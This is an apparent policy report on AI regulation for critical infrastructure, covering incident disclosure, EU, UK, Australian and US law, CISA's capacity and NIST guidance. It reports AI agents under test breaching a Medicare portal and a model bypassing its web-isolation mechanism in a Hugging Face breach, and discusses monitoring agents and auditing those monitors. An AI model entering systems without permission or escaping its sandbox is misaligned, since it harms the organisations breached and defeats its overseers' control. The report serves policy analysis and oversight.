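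Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch agents under test, because there is too much data for people to go through. An auditor couldn't read it all either, so they would have to examine a sample of runs and test the company's method of searching the rest. For example, the auditor could plant ten staged breaches in the records and measure how many the company finds and how quickly.

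The agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This would not have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the incident. It might have shortened the next 29 days, because an executive who had to approve further tests in August would have had good reason to ask whether the victim knew.

### Who would have been told about the Medicare breach

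The practices appeared four months after the breach. If they had existed when OpenAI recorded the breach, and the company had applied them immediately, it would have contacted three groups in August.

The first is the affected parties, which clearly include Services Australia. They arguably also include the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because it would want to know that an agent had tried to access its non-public data, even though the attempt failed.

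Although the victim was a government agency, the email to Services Australia took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. If the victim had been a private water company in Queensland, those officials might never have heard about the incident. An American developer might also think that notifying government means notifying its own, and report the incident to CISA, which does not run Australia's response. A developer would do better to notify the victim and the cyber security agency of the victim's country on the same day.

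The public should normally hear about an incident last. An announcement before Services Australia had repaired the portal would have shown attackers where to look. But a victim shouldn't be able to postpone publication forever, since other organisations may have the same flaw, or the same agent may have accessed their systems. The two sides could agree on a publication date, as security researchers and software vendors commonly do for vulnerabilities.

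OpenAI notified the victim, described what the agent had accessed, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It could therefore have sent the same email on the same day and still claimed to follow many of the voluntary practices. The agencies could not have made it search its records sooner, hand over the complete record of the run, or let Australian investigators question its staff. They also could not have fined it for the delay, and even a company that ignored the practices entirely would have faced only criticism.

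### What victims can do for themselves

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This criticism has considerable merit, because a victim gets a warning only if the developer notices the incident, judges it serious enough and decides to disclose it. But the agencies wrote the practices for developers, and advice to developers cannot provide a plan for everyone their agents might reach.

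In the practices, the agencies also ask developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, a measure that a victim could use at once. A utility that saw strange requests coming from an AI company's computers could then call someone able to stop the agent, without waiting months for an email.

SANS suggests that companies check whether their incident plans cover a vendor's internal test that breaches their systems: whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. OpenAI was apparently not even a vendor to the Medicare portal, so the plan should include AI companies with which the organisation has no contract. A utility could prepare a short list of requests for the developer:

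- the exact times of the agent's actions and the internet addresses it used
- every file that it read, changed or created
- where copies of the retrieved data are now, and whether the developer has used any of them to train a model
- whether other agents reached the same system
- a written promise to keep the records until the investigation ends

The utility also needs an address for security reports that someone reads every day. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre but still took a day and a half to find OpenAI's email. At a small water company, an email that arrives on a Friday evening might go unread until the only technician returns on Monday.

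## The EU AI Act and other binding law

The agencies behind the October 2026 practices could not have fined OpenAI for warning Services Australia late. The European Union relies more on binding law. Its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state, covers foreign companies that sell there, and allows large fines. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its most detailed duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Some AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk, though less than an operator might expect. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027.

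### When AI in infrastructure is high-risk

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in trains, aircraft and medical devices can also be high-risk, depending on the safety laws for those products.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property or, as in the original Act, if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the failure test can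 cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk under the guidelines only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and the organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a national government designates under a separate EU directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk when a designated water company uses it but not when an undesignated one does. A company can keep its designation secret from suppliers and ask in its tender for a product that meets the high-risk requirements.

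The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a data centre | Predicts the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing the lights |
| Water and gas | Senses pressure in a water monitoring system | Predicts gas pipeline maintenance, with separate safety systems |
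| Electricity | Detects anomalies in critical functions such as grid stability | Forecasts demand, with safety handled separately |

Some of the distinctions are very fine. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that warns the control room of a coming outage is not. The European Commission reasons that the outage warning is only one precaution among several and that a person decides how to respond, though a person may also make the decisions that the anomaly detector supports. The Commission also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances, because its link to any harm is indirect. That exclusion could be hard to defend under the failure test, since the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

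A vendor can't rely fully on these examples because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why cybersecurity tools are left out

The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. One of the Commission's examples is a program that watches a power grid's communication network for intruders and alerts security staff. It works independently of the systems that control the grid, so failing to detect an intruder leads to physical harm only if the intruder then does something dangerous. Other EU laws already require operators to defend their networks, and a long approval process could delay tools they need quickly.

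The exclusion is harder to apply to a detector like those at SWaT, which looks for attacks in the plant's physical readings. A vendor that sells it only to detect intruders can reasonably claim the exclusion. If the vendor also promises warnings of dangerous tank levels, the same model may be a safety component. A security agent that can block an engineer's commands to a valve is a more serious case, and it should not qualify for the exclusion just because it is called a cybersecurity product.

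### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act defines a provider much as the 2023 guidelines do, so an equipment vendor can be the provider of a product built on another firm's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the infrastructure operator.

For a high-risk system, the provider's main duties are these:

- **Risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them, and tests the system against measures chosen in advance. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
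- **Logging.** The system automatically records events, so that people can trace what happened. The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely. The design also has to take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state the accuracy. Backup or failsafe plans can provide robustness. If a system keeps learning in service, the provider has to limit the risk that its own biased outputs corrupt later training.
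- **Cybersecurity.** Article 15 also requires suitable measures against data poisoning, tampered models, inputs designed to deceive and attacks on confidentiality.

The provider must also control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale. Article 15 makes the attacks that researchers tried on SWaT a legal concern, but it doesn't specify how well a system must resist them. A detector whose F1 score halves when someone poisons 1% of its training data might be acceptable as one of five safeguards but not as the only one.

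Providers of the infrastructure systems listed in the annex check their own compliance. The Omnibus confirms that biometric systems are currently the only listed systems that can require an outside assessor. An operator should therefore read the compliance declaration as the provider's own statement and still ask for the test results.

Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and tell the provider if they think it has become dangerous. A water company that ignored a drifting sensor could break these rules even if the provider had met all its own duties.

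Breaching most of these duties can lead to a fine for a provider or deployer of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million could face up to €300,000. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies, which matters because many European water utilities are publicly owned.

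Makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties under the Act. For the most capable models, these include assessing serious risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the Omnibus did not change that date. A large AI company can therefore have binding duties today even if no utility uses its model for safety.

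### The new dates and the missing standards

The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by other safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system sold before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus applies this rule to the type of product, not to each unit. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, it can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. Plants often keep equipment for 15 years, so a unit sold in 2030 could still be running in 2045. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

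This exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even when a better model is available. Buyers can counter that by writing the high-risk requirements into contracts now.

Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the supporting standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. Both bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

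One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is now ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems, and the EU recognised it in October. The others were still in development that month, so providers have no harmonised standard for Article 15. They can use ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, as guidance, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity.

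### A water company buys a model that adjusts pumps

For example, a designated water company might buy software that changes the speed of its pumps from an equipment vendor that sells it under its own name and uses a third firm's model. The vendor is the provider, the water company is the deployer and the third firm is a supplier. If the system is high-risk, the Act requires the vendor and the third firm to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the vendor needs to comply. Under the voluntary guidance, the water company could not be sure that its vendor had such a contract.

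Whether the software is high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. If it only saves electricity, while an ordinary controller keeps the tank within limits and a float switch can stop the pump, it is probably not high-risk, because a bad instruction would waste power without making the plant unsafe. But if the software alone keeps the pressure in the mains within limits, it is high-risk, because too much pressure can burst a pipe and too little can let contaminated water in.

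The failsafes that CISA and its partners recommend can therefore keep an optimisation model out of the high-risk class. The vendor has to classify its product before it sees each plant, so it should state in the instructions that the software may only run behind independent limits. A company that removed those limits anyway could become the provider itself, because it would have given the software a new, high-risk purpose.

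A water company might retrain a high-risk model after changing its water source. If the retraining is a "substantial modification", the company becomes the provider. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The company would then need its own risk management, documentation and compliance check, which few water companies could manage.

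The vendor can prevent this by planning for retraining in advance. For example, its documentation could allow the company to retrain the model every three months on checked readings from its own plant, and to use the new model only if its errors on the latest month's data stay below a set limit. The vendor remains the provider if the company retrains within those terms. If the software is not high-risk, retraining it for the same purpose doesn't trigger these duties.

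When a customer becomes the provider, the Omnibus requires the vendor, as the original provider, to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The water company could then have to do the compliance work without the vendor's help, so its lawyers should check the manual for such a restriction before the purchase.

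### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds for product makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. It would apply to the pump software even if the AI Act did not class it as high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover a cloud service sold on its own, but it does cover a cloud function that a product needs to work.

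From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design such products securely, sell them with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities. They must provide security updates for as long as customers can reasonably expect to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also check components from other firms, which would include the third firm's model, and draw up an SBOM. The SBOM goes into the technical file for regulators, so a utility that wants a copy has to ask for it in the contract.

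The Cyber Resilience Act also handles automatic updates better than the 2023 guidelines did. It makes them the default where suitable, but its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security problems in their products, including products they sold before the law. If they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users. The law therefore requires some of the notice that CISA and its partners want from vendors. It doesn't cover a model that gives bad advice because of drift, since nobody is exploiting a vulnerability.

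A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, if the manufacturer's declaration shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer then avoids a duplicate assessment, but must still address threats such as poisoning, and must prove accuracy separately. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that approval of the proposed standards began in August, and according to the European Commission, the first standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November. The maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

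### What NIS2 requires of operators

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) is the EU's main law on operators' cybersecurity. It covers energy, transport, water, health and other sectors, generally for organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024, though many missed the deadline.

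Operators must manage the risks to their networks, prepare for incidents and plan how to keep services running. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. The rules have no separate chapter on AI, but operators must secure any AI system connected to their network.

NIS2 affects suppliers through the duties it places on their customers. An operator must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. The water company would therefore have a legal reason to question its pump vendor about the model. The third firm is not a direct supplier, so those questions would still have to go through the vendor.

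After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Accidents can count as well as attacks, so an operator might have to report a faulty model that disabled its control system and cut off a town's water. The maximum fine for the most important operators is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

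### Britain and Australia

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It regulates operators through the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. In November 2025, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to strengthen those regulations. The bill extends the rules to data centres and to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT, and lets regulators designate suppliers as critical if their failure could disrupt an essential service.

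A regulator could designate an AI provider, but as introduced, the bill limits designation to suppliers that deal directly with a regulated organisation. The pump vendor might qualify, but the third firm, which provides its model, would not. The maximum fine for the most serious failures is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the bill's duties need further regulations before they take effect.

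Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 binds the owners and operators of critical assets. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, explains how the Act applies to AI. Operators must run a risk management programme that covers cyber and supply chain risks, and must report cyber incidents that involve AI. The centre advises them to find out which foreign laws could force an AI vendor to disclose the operators' data. But operators have "broad discretion" over how to manage hazards, and the centre only encourages them to use a framework designed for AI.

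An AI company that stores or processes critical data for an operator may come under the Australian Act directly. Otherwise, the Act affects AI providers mainly through their customers' demands. It would not have required OpenAI, as the agent's developer, to report the Medicare breach, which is one reason Australia plans a separate AI law.

The table compares the deadlines, which start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem.

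| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure; 10 for a death; usually 15 otherwise | A full report if the first was incomplete |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product maker | 24 hours | 72 hours; then a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the 72-hour notice of an incident |
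| NIS2 | Operator | 24 hours | 72 hours; then a final report a month later |
| UK bill, as introduced | Operator or other regulated company | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Australian Act | Operator | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 for a lesser one | A written report if the first was by phone |

One attack through the pump software could require both the vendor and the water utility to report within a day, to different authorities and on different forms. The engineers who have to supply the facts may also be trying to restore the water. A utility should therefore decide beforehand who will write its reports, and ask its vendor to share the reports it files.

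### Do binding rules age too fast or cost too much?

Critics say that technology moves faster than legislation. Lawmakers finished the AI Act in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents, and had to amend it two years later, before the duties for high-risk systems took effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mostly delayed them.

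Defenders of the Act can answer that it sets out results and leaves the methods to standards, so what counts as "appropriate" robustness can differ between today's detectors and an agent in 2030. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, and the Omnibus already includes "Agentic AI" among the technologies that assessors may specialise in.

This flexibility leaves providers unable to tell what "appropriate" means until a standards body writes the standard. It also gives the standards bodies considerable influence over what the law requires. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these bodies work.

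The objection that rules become outdated is weak for reporting deadlines, because a duty to warn customers within a day makes as much sense for an AI agent as for a pump controller from 2005. The objection is stronger for detailed technical rules and for lists of examples that depend on how today's products work.

The other complaint is about cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, a vendor with 100 customers would need to recover about €400 from each, while a utility that built a system for itself would bear the whole amount. The cost might also keep small AI firms out of the market, which could leave utilities with fewer suppliers and therefore worse products or higher prices.

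The Act reduces the burden on smaller firms through simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Without rules, a vendor that pays for thorough testing can lose a tender to one that skips it, because a small utility often can't tell the two products apart. A legal minimum protects the careful vendor if regulators check compliance. Since providers of AI for infrastructure assess themselves, a vendor that skips the tests and still signs the declaration may not be caught until something fails.

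## The United States: voluntary commitments and CISA's place

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Under two presidents, the government has relied mostly on promises from AI companies and on advice from agencies such as CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025.

### The 2024 framework and its board

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The department wrote it with its AI Safety and Security Board, which Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had set up that spring under an order from President Joe Biden. The board had more than 20 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Delta Air Lines, a state governor, and several civil rights leaders.

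The framework divided the work among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on, were to vet their suppliers, control access to their data centres and watch for suspicious activity. AI developers were to design their products securely, test models for dangerous capabilities, and support independent assessments of models that posed a heightened risk to infrastructure. Operators were to keep up their ordinary security, protect customers' data when they adapted a model, tell the public how they used AI, and tell developers how the models performed.

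The request for feedback to developers was a good one. In the earlier pump example, the firm that trained the model may never learn that the model missed a breakdown unless the utility reports it. But the utility deals only with its equipment vendor, and a company that builds someone else's model into its own product doesn't clearly fit any of the five groups.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees the same day, so the framework lost the group that was meant to promote it. The framework was voluntary and had no deadlines, so it is hard to tell whether any company changed its practices because of it.

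### What six companies promised in 2026

The Trump administration obtained its own promises from six companies on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and the president signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The chief executives of four of them had sat on the 2024 board. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign, and neither did any maker of plant controllers.

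*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team confirms that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal.

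The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table lists the dates from the White House's statement, as Stan (2026) reports them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise | Date | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Only from what the company says |
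| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | By asking for the auditor's name |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | By reading the announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Hardly, since a company can miss an aim without breaking its word |

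The auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts early could warn a company that its draft standards are too weak, but could not yet audit the company against them. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could each write different ones, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

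Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, including controls against AI-driven cyberattacks. Outside evaluators already work inside some of the companies. But existing controls have failed. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Auditors are useful mainly because a company can wrongly believe that such a mechanism works.

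### Who checks, and what happens if a company breaks its word

Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's test agents can still reach the internet from an environment that should be sealed. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make management fix the problem. The accord provides no penalty if the committee does nothing. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

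The board committee will be stronger at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so even directors with no other tie to the company depend on him for their seats.

The government can respond to a broken promise, though not through the accord itself. Officials can criticise a company publicly or stop buying from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the AI task force. A company that announced an external audit and never hired an auditor might face an FTC case. A case over weak internal standards would be much harder to bring, because the accord doesn't say how strong those standards have to be.

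The administration's warnings to AI companies go further than its powers to enforce them. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

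The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection. The day before the meeting, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) described a letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

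A water utility would gain little directly even if all six companies kept every promise. The auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards. None of the dated commitments obliges a company to warn operators about a faulty model or to list what is in a product, though CISA and its partners told operators to demand both. The possible benefit is indirect, because better controls should mean that fewer AI agents enter other people's systems without permission.

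### CISA on the sidelines

Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with critical infrastructure organisations, which sounds much like CISA's job. Yet Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

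The worry is practical. If an AI company reports through Michael's system that one of its agents got into the network of a firm that makes pump controllers, someone has to find out which utilities use those controllers, call them, and help the ones that have no security staff. CISA has regional employees who know the local utilities, while intelligence and defence officials have less reason to know a water company with 12 employees.

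CISA also has fewer people for such work than it did. According to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026), the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress reduced the cut to about $300 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, Trump has proposed $2.49 billion, $386 million (about 13%) below the agency's 2025 funding. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put the proposed cut at up to $707 million and 766 jobs, apparently measured from a different baseline.

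In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had carried out for infrastructure operators. Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* linked the decision to budget cuts, while CISA said it was eliminating redundant services. Some of the assessments may well have overlapped. A large power company can pay a consultant to replace them, but James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that many water utilities have one person handling cybersecurity in their spare time. Lewis had met with a big state's water utility association two years earlier and found it "helpless".

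Axios reported in May that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and had not received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". An agency without access to a model has to rely on others to tell it what attackers could do with it.

Under the White House's June 2026 order, CISA shares responsibility with the Treasury and the NSA for setting up classified tests of models, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. The early-access scheme is voluntary and doesn't allow the government to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July, the White House also announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on flaws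 found by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Early warning of such flaws could help a plant that patches slowly more than anything in the accord.

### The administration's reply and CISA's priorities

The administration denies neglecting cyber defence. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, as saying that the president had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority"; she cited the creation of the task force. CISA is hiring again. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said that roughly 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that the agency planned at least 600 more hires. A thousand recruits would roughly match the number of people who left, though new employees need time to build the same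 contacts.

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that these hires were "not durable" because the administration was also proposing deeper cuts. An operator deciding whether to rely on CISA next year would do well to wait until Congress passes a budget, since temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

Turnover in federal cyber leadership adds to the uncertainty. Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that in late September Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, urged company leaders to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure. He and Clayton were also to run the task force's working group on the accord. By late November, Cairncross was no longer director, and Clayton was temporarily filling the post while holding two other jobs. A former senior official told Sabin that the country had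 "no cyber leadership team in place".

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. At a hearing on 19 November, the nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). Senators from both parties oppose the nomination. CISA's spokesperson defended it, saying LoSapio has the technical expertise and leadership the agency needs.

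By then, Andersen had set his own priorities. In a memo of 2 November, he told CISA's leaders to concentrate on risky dependencies between infrastructure sectors, significant cyber threats and systemic vulnerabilities, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the strategy that preceded the memo in October, which included a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do. A small agency probably should concentrate on dependencies, because one flaw in a widely used controller, or one failure at an AI provider that serves 500 utilities, can do more harm than a weakness in any single plant. However, this leaves less individual help for a single plant with weak security.

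CISA has kept writing guidance during the cuts. It co-wrote the principles for operational technology, the advice on AI agents, the zero-trust guide and the October practices on AI incidents, and it led or published most of them after the cuts had begun. A few specialists can write a document that thousands of operators read, but visiting those operators takes hundreds of people, and CISA has reduced that work. The utilities that depend most on CISA lose the most, because large companies have staff who can apply the advice themselves. Axios notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring the old budget would not guarantee that small utilities got what they need.

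### Federal purchasing

The federal government can require its suppliers to do things that it only recommends to everyone else. The administration has already used this power over AI models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for the most advanced models the government buys to reflect "objective truth" and not ideological bias, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Officials could do the same for security, for example by buying only from AI companies that promise to notify the victims of an agent's intrusion within 72 hours.

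Such a promise would have more force than the accord. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Justice Department has used the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. Since AI companies often sell the same models to government and private customers, a utility could benefit from controls that a federal department demands.

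This works only for companies that want federal business, so it would affect the large AI companies but perhaps not the small firm whose model is in the pump software. Federal buyers also need enough expertise to choose good conditions. According to Sabin, Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told reporters he wants CISA to help agencies make informed technology purchases. That would give CISA's reduced staff one more task.

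### What the electricity regulator can require

Sector regulators can impose binding rules directly on operators, and the power grid has the most developed rules. Breaking the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's security standards can cost a utility more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover AI only as part of the equipment it runs on, so a utility has to work out whether they apply to each product.

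The standards mainly cover devices whose failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. A model that sets the output of a large generator every few seconds would normally be covered, but one that predicts a transformer failure 30 days ahead would not, however much the utility relies on it. The standards also cover tools that monitor the networks of the more important covered systems, so they could apply to an AI intrusion detector there. The EU, by contrast, excludes such tools from its high-risk class.

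For the more important systems, the utility must do several things that matter for AI:

- It keeps a record of the software installed, including versions, and checks how a change affects security. This should catch an update that brings a new model, if the vendor gives the update a new version number.
- It looks for new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install them or to write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A flaw could therefore stay open for 70 days without any breach of the rules, although attackers may need only a few.
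- It has a plan for supply chain risks when it buys equipment. The plan covers how vendors report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the utility verifies that software is genuine, and how it controls vendors' remote access.

The supply chain standard is compulsory but otherwise resembles the demands that CISA and its partners want operators to make of vendors. It expressly excludes the actual contract terms and whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility can comply by following its plan and asking for notice of incidents, even if the vendor refuses. The regulator has no power over the vendor, and it would be unfair to fine a utility because its only supplier would not sign.

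Writing a standard specifically for AI would take years. In January 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered a standard for monitoring traffic inside grid networks. It approved the standard in June 2025, and the first utilities must comply in October 2028. Explaining how the existing rules apply to models would be quicker. The regulator could, for instance, confirm that a new model version counts as a software change.

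Water systems have much weaker rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two industry associations sued. Federal law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, every five years. A utility that installs an AI product a month after its assessment could wait almost five years before assessing the product.

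### NIST's profiles and overlays

Regulators and buyers need precise guidance to cite, and NIST has been writing it. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. It helps organisations set priorities but does not include pass-or-fail criteria.

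The control overlays are more specific. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, such as giving each account only the access it needs, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. In a concept paper from August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The utility with the pump software would use the overlay for predictive models, and the firm that trained the model would use the one for developers. An overlay for agents could turn the access rule into a setting an inspector can check, such as read-only access to service records.

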